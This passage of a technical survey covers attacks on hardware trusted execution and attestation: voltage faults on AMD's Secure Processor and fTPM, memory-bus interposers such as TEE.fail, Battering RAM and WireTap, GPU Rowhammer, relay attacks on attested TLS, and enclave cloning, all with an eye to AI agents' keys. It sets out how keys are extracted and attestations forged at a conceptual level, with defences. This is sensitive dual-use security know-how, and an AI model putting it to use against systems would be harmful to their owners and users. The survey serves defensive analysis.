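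The researchers expected a real fix to require changes to the hardware or the permanent start-up code. AMD does not count physical attacks among the threats its confidential VMs protect against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives that reason for not fixing an attack on server memory. Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), a summary of another AMD notice, mentions integrity checks that "may deter" voltage faults on newer server chips. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* says researchers have since reported using voltage faults to run their own code on a Zen 4 desktop chip. This does not show that the attack works on Zen 4 servers, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer generation is safe.

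### From AMD's processor to the TPM inside it

The same small processor runs the firmware TPM in many AMD laptops and desktops. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the voltage attack to extract the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. They demonstrated it on a Lenovo laptop and two desktops, with Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. With practice, they could attack a new machine in two to three hours, using equipment that cost less than $200.

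The attack exposed the TPM's entire stored state. A TPM can require a PIN or particular software measurements before it allows the use of a key, but an attacker who has decrypted the stored data can bypass these rules. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption also uses the PIN as a further layer of encryption, but a four-digit PIN adds little protection. Jacob and colleagues estimated that an attacker could guess one in half a second, compared with 3.5 days on a separate TPM that limits the number of guesses.

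The extracted secret never changes, so an attacker could still use it after losing physical access to the laptop. Somebody could copy it before the laptop reaches its buyer, and would later need only the current contents of the motherboard's flash chip, which software with enough privileges can sometimes read. The rest of the process took the team about 15 minutes. An AI agent's login key could therefore be vulnerable even if the TPM created it long after the physical attack.

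AMD rated the problem high severity in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*. Jacob and colleagues saw no effective software fix for the chips they tested. Earlier Zen 1 and Zen+ processors have a permanent flaw that should make the attack possible without a voltage fault, although the team did not build a full attack for them. A separate TPM would avoid this weakness, but EUCLEAK and TPM-FAIL show that a separate chip can have its own. A login rule that requires only "a TPM" does not distinguish between these devices.

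### A 2026 attack that needs no physical access

An attacker no longer needs physical access to extract the root secret of the VCEK from Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server generation. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did it using software alone. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, which a data centre operator can often do remotely. Confidential VMs are meant to protect customers from such an operator.

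The attack combines two flaws. The first is in how the processor decrypts its firmware. AMD had disclosed it in 2021 but published few details, and Shen and Qin worked out how to use it to run their own code on the Secure Processor with an old firmware version. AMD anticipated that old firmware might be insecure, so it designed the chip to prevent such firmware from reading the root secret directly. The second flaw is that the designers protected the relevant fuses against reading but not properly against writing. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One permanently adds the attacker's public key to the chip, which then accepts malicious firmware with a high version number. The other uses a side channel to recover the secret one bit at a time.

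An attacker with the root secret can forge an attestation for any firmware version, so requiring the latest update does not protect a customer. An update also cannot change a secret already in the fuses. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a security notice on the first. Shen and Qin have released the code for the whole attack. They demonstrated it only on Milan, so their work does not show that later server generations have the same flaws.

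### AI accelerators' own keys

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an extraction of an AI accelerator's own identity key. On an Nvidia H100, stealing the Device Identity Key would be more serious than stealing an attestation key, because the thief could use it to certify attestation keys of their own. A stolen attestation key would be useful for less time if Gu and colleagues are right that it changes with the measured firmware.

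The lack of a published attack is only modest evidence that these keys are safe, because researchers took years to analyse AMD's Secure Processor and Nvidia keeps much of its design private. Nvidia has at least considered voltage faults. Buhren and Krachenfels cite an Nvidia patent for a circuit in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor one another's voltage and raise an alarm. They thought the idea promising but warned that it might miss some faults. The patent also does not show which products, if any, contain the circuit.

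### Keys that merely sit in GPU memory

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stole keys a program had loaded into GPU memory, which are very different from an identity key in the GPU's fuses. The attack used Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells changes some bits in a neighbouring row. It changes bits in the GPU's page tables, which record which areas of memory each program may use. The attacker's program can then read and alter the memory of every other program on that GPU.

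The victim in their test was using cuPQC, an Nvidia library for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The library keeps its secret keys in GPU memory while it works, and a malicious program taking turns on the same GPU could read them. The attacker needed only permission to run programs on the GPU, not administrator privileges or physical access. The team also copied a language model's weights from GPU memory and used another flaw, in Nvidia's driver, to take control of the whole computer. The takeover took less than 20 seconds, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

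These results come from narrow test conditions. The GPU was an RTX A6000, a workstation model with GDDR6 memory, and its error correction was off. Error correction can repair some changed bits, but it slows such GPUs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default on GPUs of this kind. Large data-centre GPUs generally use another type of memory, HBM, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on HBM when the team wrote. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer.

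GPUBreach did not reach the GPU's fused identity key, and it would not reveal a key that stays inside a separate TPM. This is a strong reason to keep an agent's login key out of GPU memory when the agent shares a GPU with other programs.

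## Recovering attestation keys from server memory

A server TEE encrypts the data it sends to ordinary memory modules, so someone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that get past this protection with cheap equipment. The most serious, TEE.fail, copied the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to prove it is genuine.

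### Why servers use encryption that repeats

Intel first made SGX for PCs, and that version encrypted memory in a way that never repeated itself. The processor gave each block of memory a version number, which changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes this kind of scheme, with 64-byte blocks, by a short formula (*Secure Scattered Memory* (2024)):

ciphertext = data XOR AES(address, version)

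AES, a standard cipher, used a secret key to turn the address and version number into random-looking bits. If a program wrote the same data twice to the same place, the version number differed and the two ciphertexts looked unrelated. The processor also used a tree of checks on the version numbers, with the top of the tree kept inside the chip, to stop anyone from putting back an old block together with its old version number.

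This adds a lot of overhead for a large memory. A 64-bit version number for every 64-byte block takes up an extra eighth of the memory, or 128 GB per terabyte, not counting the tree. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper first published in 2021. Intel wanted to go from 512 MB of encrypted memory to 1 TB, according to *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), a summary of TEE.fail for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. That would have taken four more levels, and fetching entries from the tree was already slowing programs down. Intel therefore removed the tree from its server processors, which left only a small delay from encryption.

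Server processors from Intel and AMD now encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a type of encryption originally designed for disks, or a close relative. The ciphertext depends on the data, the key and the address, but not on a version number. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The same data at a different address gives a different ciphertext.

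Intel knew about the weakness. Johnson and colleagues warn in a note in their paper that the server scheme stops a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once, but not one who watches it while the data changes.

### Reading a nonce from repeated ciphertext

An attacker who watches the memory can look for the secret nonce *k* used to make an ECDSA signature, because anyone who learns *k* for one signature can calculate the private key. Signing software usually processes *k* a few bits at a time, looking up each group of bits in a small precomputed table. The table entries are not secret, but the order in which the program uses them reveals *k*.

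Suppose a program handles two bits at a time, so that its table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. Suppose also that it copies every entry it handles to the same place in memory. It first prepares all four entries in order and then uses the three that its nonce requires:

| What the program writes | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a version number |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 0, while preparing the table | 9E | 41 |
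| Entry 1, while preparing the table | 27 | C8 |
| Entry 2, while preparing the table | B3 | 0F |
| Entry 3, while preparing the table | 58 | 96 |
| Entry for the first two bits of *k* | B3 | 7A |
| Entry for the next two bits | 58 | D5 |
| Entry for the last two bits | 27 | 1C |

An observer who knows the program knows the order of the first four writes, and so learns the ciphertext for each entry. The next three ciphertexts match those of entries 2, 3 and 1, so the nonce is 2 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 1 = 45. The observer can work this out without breaking AES or learning its key. In the last column, no ciphertext repeats, so the observer can't match later writes to earlier ones.

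Real signing software is more complicated, but TEE.fail uses the same principle. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the program's table, then used it to identify the entries the program used. Signing code that takes the same time for every nonce prevents timing attacks such as TPM-FAIL but not this one, because the leak is in the values that reach memory. The attack also needed far less data than TPM-FAIL, because one signature was enough.

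### TEE.fail: from one signature to any report

The attacker needs physical access to the server to fit a device between a memory module and its slot and record the traffic between them. TEE.fail, the first such attack on DDR5, the current generation of server memory, used a device that the researchers built for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. In earlier research, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded only the addresses that an enclave used and inferred secrets from the pattern.

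The attacker also needs control of the operating system. A server with SGX or TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs, spreads its data over at least 16 memory channels, and the device can observe only one. Control of the operating system lets attackers move the data they want to that channel, force it out of the processor's cache and into memory, and pause the enclave at the right moments. An outsider would find it difficult to get both physical access and control of the operating system, but a server's operator already has both.

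The target was a key in the middle of Intel's certificate chain, which works like this:

1. The processor derives a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from a secret in its fuses. In a server with several processors, it derives the PCK from random keys that the processors create together when someone first sets up the server. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK.
2. A small program from Intel, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, uses the PCK to certify an attestation key.
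3. Another Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, uses the attestation key to sign reports about customers' enclaves and confidential VMs.

Both Intel programs run as enclaves on the main processor, so their data passes through the same memory modules as other programs' data. Chuang and colleagues used their device to extract the PCK from a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor. They then created an attestation key and certified it with the stolen PCK. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without using a TEE.

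The server had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification software can return, so a customer could not have avoided the attack by insisting on the latest patches. The extraction took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain on TEEs. To demonstrate the attack, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it also passed as "UpToDate". A customer who compared the measurements with expected values would have noticed the nonsense, but the forger could just as easily have filled in the expected values.

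The researchers also set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine stolen key. Intel responded in November by adding the key's certificate to its revocation list, and warned that verifiers with an older copy of the list would still accept the fakes. Revocation worked here because the researchers had announced what they were doing. Intel would have much less reason to revoke a stolen PCK if the thief used it quietly.

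The team then tested forged attestations against real applications. BuilderNet, which helps assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on TDX to stop its operators from exploiting the transactions they handle. A dishonest operator with forged attestations could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The engineer at Ritual adds that the researchers used a test installation of BuilderNet, not the live one.

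### A genuine GPU in another computer

TEE.fail also defeated Nvidia's confidential computing without extracting Nvidia's fused device key or any GPU's attestation key. It made a customer accept a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

This is possible because a GPU's report does not identify the confidential VM using the GPU. The customer relies on the program identified in the CPU's attestation to link the two. If that program works as intended, it checks the GPU attached to its own machine before sending it any work.

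An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation can run a different program while claiming to run the honest one. That program can obtain a report from a GPU elsewhere and present it as its own. The researchers copied a key only on the Intel side of this attack. They simply relayed the Nvidia GPU's report, so replacing the GPU or its key would not have stopped them.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two applications built with Dstack, a Phala Network toolkit that lets developers move existing programs into TDX with few changes. One application hosts Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to run code and view the results in a browser, and the other is a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The operator of such a server could have read any confidential prompts that customers sent to it.

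### What the researchers took from AMD servers

The AMD results are narrower and come from a server with Zen 5 processors, which have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding. AMD introduced it because the hypervisor could previously read a confidential VM's encrypted memory and look for repeated ciphertexts. The feature blocks those reads, but the same ciphertext still travels to the memory modules, where a device can record it.

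Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract a customer's signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. They do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's own attestations.

The only attestation keys the researchers extracted were Intel's, but some press reports make it easy to think otherwise. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that an attacker could extract cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and also attestation keys, without saying whose. The Hacker News (2025) quoted a more careful statement by the researchers, in which the extracted keys included attestation keys only "in some cases".

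The difference probably comes from where each company does its signing. AMD's attestations come from its separate Secure Processor, and Shen and Qin describe a storage block inside that processor's cryptographic unit that holds keys in use. A device on the memory modules would not capture a key that stays there. Intel's PCK is also derived from secrets inside the processor, but it passes through main memory when an enclave uses it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, treats key extraction as a danger for TEEs that hold attestation keys in main memory, and names SGX and TDX.

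Keeping the attestation key out of main memory therefore prevents this kind of forgery, but not other attacks. The AMD Secure Processor has itself been vulnerable, including to voltage faults and the software attack on the Milan generation. An attacker who can read a confidential VM's memory also may not need to forge a report. Such a VM often creates a key pair for encrypted connections and includes the public key in its attestation report, so that customers can verify what they are connecting to. An attacker who copies the private key from memory can pose as the VM described in the genuine report. An AI agent's login key can be copied in the same way if the agent signs with it inside a confidential VM.

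The researchers showed on Intel hardware that an attacker can steal an application's secrets without any attestation key. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential transactions, gives every participating server the same master key and relies on SGX to hide it from the servers' operators. The researchers extracted one server's private key directly from the Secret enclave and used it to obtain the master key, though they could also have used their stolen PCK to join the network under false pretences. Because the private key came from Secret's enclave, better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this.

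### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers from the same universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue, published WireTap a month before TEE.fail. WireTap matched ciphertexts in the same way, but on servers with older DDR4 memory. The attack obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes, and reports forged with that key passed Intel's verification software. The researchers demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks. They joined the test network of one, Secret Network, with a forged attestation and received the secret from which the network derives its other keys. WireTap applied only to SGX, so unlike TEE.fail, it did not threaten confidential VMs.

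Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that records traffic and also changes where data goes, so that two addresses the processor treats as separate lead to the same place in memory. This is called aliasing, and an attacker can use it to get around the processor's checks on who may read or write which addresses.

Johnson and colleagues explain that those checks matter because SGX encrypts all enclaves with the same key and relies on access rules to keep them apart. Intel designed its servers to detect an alias between protected and unprotected memory whenever a program reads the data. But Johnson and colleagues found no way to add such a check to the hardware for two addresses that are both inside protected memory. Instead, trusted firmware looks for these aliases when the server starts, so a device that behaves normally at start-up and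 creates an alias later would pass.

Intel (2025) acknowledges that Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will, and that both it and WireTap can reach SGX attestation keys. The Battering RAM device costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven. Researchers at the university had already used aliasing against confidential VMs in a 2024 attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but the Battering RAM team confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the newer attack.

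| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Main targets | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the device does | records traffic | redirects data | records traffic |
| Cost of equipment | under $1,000 | under €50 | under $1,000 |
| Main result on Intel | SGX attestation key, forged SGX reports | reading and writing of enclave memory | PCK, forged SGX and TDX reports |

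Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three attacks and gives the attacker the most control over memory, since the other two only let the attacker observe it. TEE.fail matters most for AI servers, because it affects newer machines and the confidential VMs that Nvidia's GPU attestation depends on. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 family as affected, and describes the other two attacks as specific to the third generation.

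### The dispute over physical attackers

Intel and AMD say their TEEs are not meant to resist these attacks. Intel did not add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, saying its 2021 paper had already described the limits of the encryption. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD also treats TEE.fail as out of scope and plans no fix.

The researchers reply that many people use TEEs in exactly the situations the vendors exclude. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server anywhere, provided it presents a valid attestation. The server's operator owns the machine and is the person the other participants have least reason to trust. Some of these projects had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a laboratory, which is hard to defend now that the equipment costs less than the server. The WireTap researchers advised such networks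 to stop accepting arbitrary servers as trusted members. Schneier goes further and argues that physical access is precisely what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

The vendors are right about the record, since Intel had published the limitation four years earlier. But customers hear a promise that the cloud company cannot see their data, even though the company has physical access to all its servers. With deterministic encryption, that promise holds only if the company prevents its staff from tampering with the memory. A customer of a confidential VM therefore still has to trust the operator's physical security, even if the TEE protects against the operator's software as designed.

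This trust may be reasonable when the operator is a large cloud company. The engineer at Ritual points to the guards, biometric locks and cameras at Google's data centres, and argues that an attack like TEE.fail is "loud" because somebody has to bring in the equipment, install it in a working server and get the results out, with a good chance that a colleague notices. An insider could still carry out the attack, but a customer who worries only about hackers and curious administrators is much better off with a TEE than without one.

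Guards do not prevent forged reports, however, because an attacker can extract a PCK from their own server, as with AMD's attestation keys. Sakurai considers such an attacker, who runs the victim's work on a machine they can physically access while pretending that it runs in a well-guarded data centre. An ordinary Intel attestation, like a GPU's report, does not show where the server is or who owns it. Several proposals, including *Proof of Cloud* (2025), would add that information.

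Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can add a cryptographic check that detects changes to encrypted memory. Intel says this mode provides additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It should not stop TEE.fail, because an attacker who only records ciphertexts does not change them. Intel lists both processor families as affected by TEE.fail.

Preventing TEE.fail itself would require encryption whose output does not repeat when the same data is rewritten. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable for as long as they run. A new design would have to avoid the overhead that led Intel to drop version numbers. Chuang and colleagues say such a design needs more research, and in September 2026 Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for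 a robust fix in hardware.

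## Using a key without copying it

An attacker can impersonate the owner of a hardware-bound key even if the key never leaks. Malware on the same machine can request signatures, an attacker elsewhere can forward a verifier's challenge to the chip, and the machine's operator can start a second copy of the software that has permission to use the key.

### Malware that asks for signatures

To get a signature from a TPM, a program gives a command to the operating system, which passes it to the chip. The command specifies a key and the data to sign, plus a password if the key has one. It doesn't identify the program that sent it. The TPM receives the same bytes from an AI agent as from malware, so it signs for both.

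An owner can protect a TPM key with a password. This works when a person types the password, but an unattended agent has to keep it on the machine, where malware running under the same user account can usually read it. The owner can also set the TPM to use the key only if its registers, which record what the machine loaded, hold the expected measurements. This stops a thief who starts the machine with a different operating system. But the registers don't show which program is sending a command, and malware that arrives after start-up normally leaves them unchanged.

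Unlike the TPM, the operating system can identify the process that makes a request. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses SELinux, a Linux security feature, to let only one background program use the TPM's attestation key. The TPM does not enforce this rule, so an attacker who takes over the core of the operating system can remove it.

An enclave has a similar weakness, because an ordinary program outside it has to call its functions. Attestation covers the code inside the enclave but not the caller. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a malicious program can load a genuine enclave and then give it false inputs, alter its results or call its functions in the wrong order, and the attestation will still be valid. If an agent's enclave signs payments, for example, malware could supply a different amount or recipient.

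Malware may be able to benefit from the key after it loses access to the machine. Under the DPoP standard, each use of an access token must be accompanied by a dated statement signed with the key. Malware could have the chip sign a batch of these statements dated over the next hour, then use them on another computer until the token expires. A service can prevent this by requiring each statement to include a number the service recently chose, but the standard makes this optional.

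### Forwarding a challenge to the genuine machine

In a relay, the attacker needs no software on the genuine machine. Suppose a company wants to send confidential documents to an AI agent in a confidential VM. Its software connects using TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, in which a server proves its name with a certificate and a matching private key. The attacker has obtained that TLS key, perhaps from cloud equipment that handles connections for the agent, and can redirect the company's traffic. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, describe how the attack then proceeds:

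1. The company's software opens a connection, which actually ends at the attacker's computer, and sends a fresh challenge, say 4172.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine VM and sends it 4172.
3. The VM's hardware signs a report containing 4172 and the correct measurements.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the company.
5. The company's software finds a valid signature, the right measurements and the number it has just chosen, so it sends the documents.

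The attacker can decrypt the documents, because the company's connection ends at the attacker's computer. The attacker can also pass them to the real agent and return its answer. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that the company may therefore get exactly the result it expected, even though it has lost confidentiality. The use of a borrowed GPU report in TEE.fail was also a relay.

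The fresh challenge does not stop a relay, because it prevents only the reuse of old answers, and in a relay the genuine hardware answers the current challenge. A time limit would be of little use within a data centre, where forwarding a message can take less than a millisecond, while a separate TPM took 210 milliseconds just to produce its report in tests by Weinhold and colleagues.

### Tying the report to the connection

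The client needs evidence that the machine described in the report is the machine at the other end of its connection. TLS offers a way to get this evidence, because both ends create a new shared secret for each connection. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*^*x* mod *p*, where *g* and *p* are public. The server picks a secret number *y* and sends *g*^*y* mod *p*. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret number, modulo *p*, and both get *g*^(*xy*) mod *p*. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper cannot feasibly calculate this shared secret.

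In a small example, *g* = 5 and *p* = 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8, and the server picks 15 and sends 19. Both then calculate the shared secret 2. An attacker between them can forward 8 and 19 unchanged, or replace them with numbers whose secrets the attacker knows. If the attacker picks 13 for the client's connection and 3 for the server's, the client receives 21 and the server receives 10:

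| | Client's shared secret | Server's shared secret | Can the attacker read the traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker forwards the numbers | 2 | 2 | no |
| Attacker replaces the numbers | 18 | 5 | yes |

The server can include a hash of its shared secret in its report, and the client can compare it with a hash of its own secret. If the attacker only forwards the numbers, the hashes match, but the attacker cannot read anything. If the attacker replaces the numbers, the report contains a hash of 5 while the client computes a hash of 18, so the client disconnects.

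TLS+RA, a protocol by Weinhold and colleagues, works this way. Its hash also covers the challenge and the opening messages of the connection. Even with the server's TLS key, the attacker cannot pass the check, because the shared secret cannot be worked out from that key. TLS+RA needs no extra exchange of messages. On an AMD server with a simulated network delay of 80 milliseconds each way, opening a connection took about 5% longer. The protocol requires a change to the TLS software, which normally does not provide the necessary information until the connection is open.

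### How strong does the link have to be?

Many systems instead link the report to the server's public TLS key. This works as long as the matching private key stays inside the TEE. If the private key leaks, an attacker can use it on another computer and still obtain reports from the genuine machine.

NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes such a flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on AMD and Intel servers. The attacker first has to extract a temporary TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 were vulnerable, and there was no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026.

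The researchers who found the flaw want developers to stop attesting while a connection is still opening. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocol models for attacks, and found that none of seven ways to link a report to a connection prevented relays. The seven included links to the client's challenge, to the server's public key and to both. The July slides *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) use an AI agent as the genuine machine and list a Meta AI system that included only the client's random number from the TLS exchange. Meta later updated its specification, but the September draft still lists it as vulnerable.

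A competing IETF draft by Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, links the report to the server's public key and the opening messages. Sheffer and colleagues say this prevents relays, provided that the TEE creates the private key and never releases it. They acknowledge that a compromised host could run the connection outside the TEE and request reports from inside it, so the TEE has to check that it holds the private key. Sardar and colleagues object that the link contains only information that an attacker can also see, with no shared secret.

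The two groups differ mainly over whether to plan for a leaked TLS key. Planning for one is safer, since a software bug could leak the key even if the TEE's hardware is sound. An attacker who can read a TEE's memory may be able to steal the data without a relay, but a stolen TLS key could also let them intercept connections after they lose that access. Sakurai suggests reducing this risk with certificates that show who owns the machine.

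Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection opens, when the report can cover the keys that protect the actual data. This takes longer. In tests by Weinhold and colleagues on an AMD server, attesting afterwards more than doubled the time to open a connection, compared with plain TLS, once the network delay reached 10 milliseconds. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to this approach in September.

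Sardar and colleagues also argue that these protocols are among the weakest parts of confidential computing, because the Cocos flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and TEE.fail has none. That comparison is misleading. TEE.fail has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks, so the missing score doesn't mean that it does little damage.

### TLSLatch and PRA-TLS

TLSLatch, by Gu, Chen and colleagues, protects existing services without changing their applications or TLS software. A program inside the confidential VM watches connections as they open and puts a hash of the server's number (19 in the example above) into a report. Another program on the client's computer holds back outgoing data until it has checked the report against the number the client received. If an attacker has substituted 21, the genuine VM will not produce a report for it, because none of its connections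 sent 21.

The server's number is public, so including it in a report proves nothing unless the VM's software attests only numbers that its own connections use. TLSLatch therefore depends on that software and on the VM keeping the matching secret numbers. Its security argument also excludes the TLS shortcuts for resuming earlier connections.

PRA-TLS checks which program is calling an enclave. Before the enclave starts work, a background program with access to the TPM measures the caller's code. The TPM then signs that measurement, the machine's start-up measurements and the verifier's challenge. To rule out a relay from another machine, the background program uses its own enclave. Each enclave encrypts the challenge with a key it derives from the processor. The two enclaves then compare the results, which match only if both are on the same machine.

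| | TLSLatch | PRA-TLS |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | the connection ends in an approved confidential VM | an approved program on an approved machine is calling the enclave |
| What it binds | the server's number for this connection | the challenge, the caller's code and the start-up measurements |
| What it assumes | the VM's software is correct and its temporary secrets do not leak | the operating system's core, its access rules and the background program remain intact, and nobody moves the TPM |
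| Measured cost | 2.89–5.84 ms more than plain TLS for a 1 KB request | median of 1,301 ms to open a connection, compared with 2.758 ms for plain TLS |

The delays were measured on different hardware, and PRA-TLS does more work for each connection, including creating a new key pair, which takes about 170 milliseconds. A delay of 1.3 seconds would be acceptable for an agent that keeps one connection open all day but not for one that makes hundreds of short connections.

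TLSLatch limits how many connections a server can accept, because the server has to produce a report for each. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, the server handled about 271 a second. A batch mode, which covers many connections with one report, raised this to 2,894, or 94% of the speed of plain TLS. But confirmation then arrived more than four seconds after the oldest connection in each batch. By then, the client might already have sent its secrets to an attacker.

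The evidence for PRA-TLS is less complete. Sasaki and colleagues used an automated prover to check that their design resists replayed, forged and relayed evidence, but their model left out the details of TLS and the enclave's own attestation. Those parts come from RA-TLS, an Intel protocol that PRA-TLS extends. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found attacks on RA-TLS that divert a client's connection, and the PRA-TLS proof does not rule these out. Measuring programs while a machine runs is also difficult. Sasaki and colleagues cite tests of Keylime, which uses the same Linux measurement feature. Researchers found five ways to evade detection in those tests, and ordinary software updates caused false alarms.

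### Two agents, one allowance

PRA-TLS can recognise enclaves on the same machine because the processor gives them the same key. A dishonest operator can exploit this by starting one enclave twice.

An AI purchasing agent might have an allowance of $100. Its enclave holds the key that signs payments and saves the remaining balance in an encrypted file. The operator could let the agent spend $80, stop it, replace the file with an older version and restart the agent with $100. To prevent this attack, called a rollback, the enclave can store the value of a monotonic counter, which can only go up, in each file. If the old file contains 7 and the counter is at 8, the enclave rejects the file.

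The counter may not help if the operator starts two copies before either of them spends anything:

| | Copy A's balance | Copy B's balance | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies load the file | $100 | $100 | 7 |
| Copy A pays $80 | $20 | $100 | 8 |
| Copy B pays $90 | $20 | $10 | 9 |

The two copies have spent $170 under one identity. Each seller received a valid signature from the right key, and both copies pass attestation. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) explains that the copies have to run at the same time. If copy B started after copy A had saved its new balance of $20, copy B would load that balance.

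The table describes an enclave that checks the counter only when it loads the file. Checking it before every payment would expose copy B if both copies had to use the same counter. However, Briongos and colleagues say that SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud.

An agent outside an enclave can have the same problem. If two copies run on one laptop and each keeps its own record of spending, the TPM will sign for both.

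### Which applications are vulnerable

Of the 72 applications that Briongos and colleagues studied, 14 are vulnerable. Five of these keep a database in memory, so an operator running clones can show different customers different versions of the same data. Seven others, including the three with monotonic counters, save their state to disk, as the purchasing agent does. The last two mix many users' requests together to hide who made each one. An operator can divide those users among several clones, which leaves fewer people in each group and makes them easier to identify.

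Databases were vulnerable most often, at nine of 14. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable, perhaps because a program that only trains or runs a model may have no balance or shared record for an attacker to split. An agent that tracks its spending is more like the databases. The overall rate of about 20% may not apply to SGX software in general, because the researchers sampled from two published lists and excluded projects without proper documentation. Briongos and Soriente also carried out a cloning attack on BI-SGX, an open-source application, after adding the counters that earlier researchers had recommended for it.

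*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 blockchain designs that use TEEs and found cloning attacks on three networks already handling real transactions. On Phala and Secret Network, an operator could answer a customer's query from a clone that held outdated or different data. Ten chooses by lottery who proposes the next batch of transactions, so an operator could start many enclaves to improve the odds of winning.

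Even a program that stores nothing may be worth cloning. Wilde and colleagues note that if its output is partly random, the operator can run many copies and keep the most favourable result. Language model output is often partly random, so an operator could run many copies of an agent, pick the decision they prefer, and present it with a genuine attestation.

### Detecting clones through the cache

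CloneBuster, which Briongos and Soriente introduced in 2023, lets an enclave check for copies of itself without outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The cache is divided into groups of slots, and data assigned to the same group competes for space.

1. The enclave selects certain groups according to its program's identity, so every copy of the program selects the same ones.
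2. It fills those groups with its own data.
3. It repeatedly reads the data and times each read. A fast read means that the data is still in the cache, and a slow one means that something has displaced it.
4. A simple classifier looks at the pattern of fast and slow reads. Two clones keep displacing each other's data, which produces a different pattern from the one that unrelated programs cause.

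CloneBuster is designed to work even if the operator controls the operating system. It slowed applications by at most 4% and added about 800 lines of code to each enclave. Its F1 score reached 0.99 even when another program used the cache heavily.

A score of 0.99 is good for a single check, but an enclave that runs for months could still raise many false alarms. If one check in a hundred gave a false alarm, an enclave that checked every minute would raise about 14 a day. It would need to wait for several positive results in a row before shutting down, which would give a clone more time to act. CloneBuster also does not detect rollbacks. Its designers recommend combining it with counters, which SGX users in the cloud do not have.

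A more reliable solution is to keep the important record outside the operator's control. If a bank tracks the purchasing agent's balance, it will refuse the second payment however many copies of the agent exist. Eleven of the 72 applications relied on a trusted outside party in this way, and nine of those used a shared ledger. The application then depends on the outside party's speed and availability. Wilde and colleagues also recommend giving each running enclave a temporary identity so that verifiers can distinguish clones, but this alone does not protect an enclave that has to restore its state after a restart.

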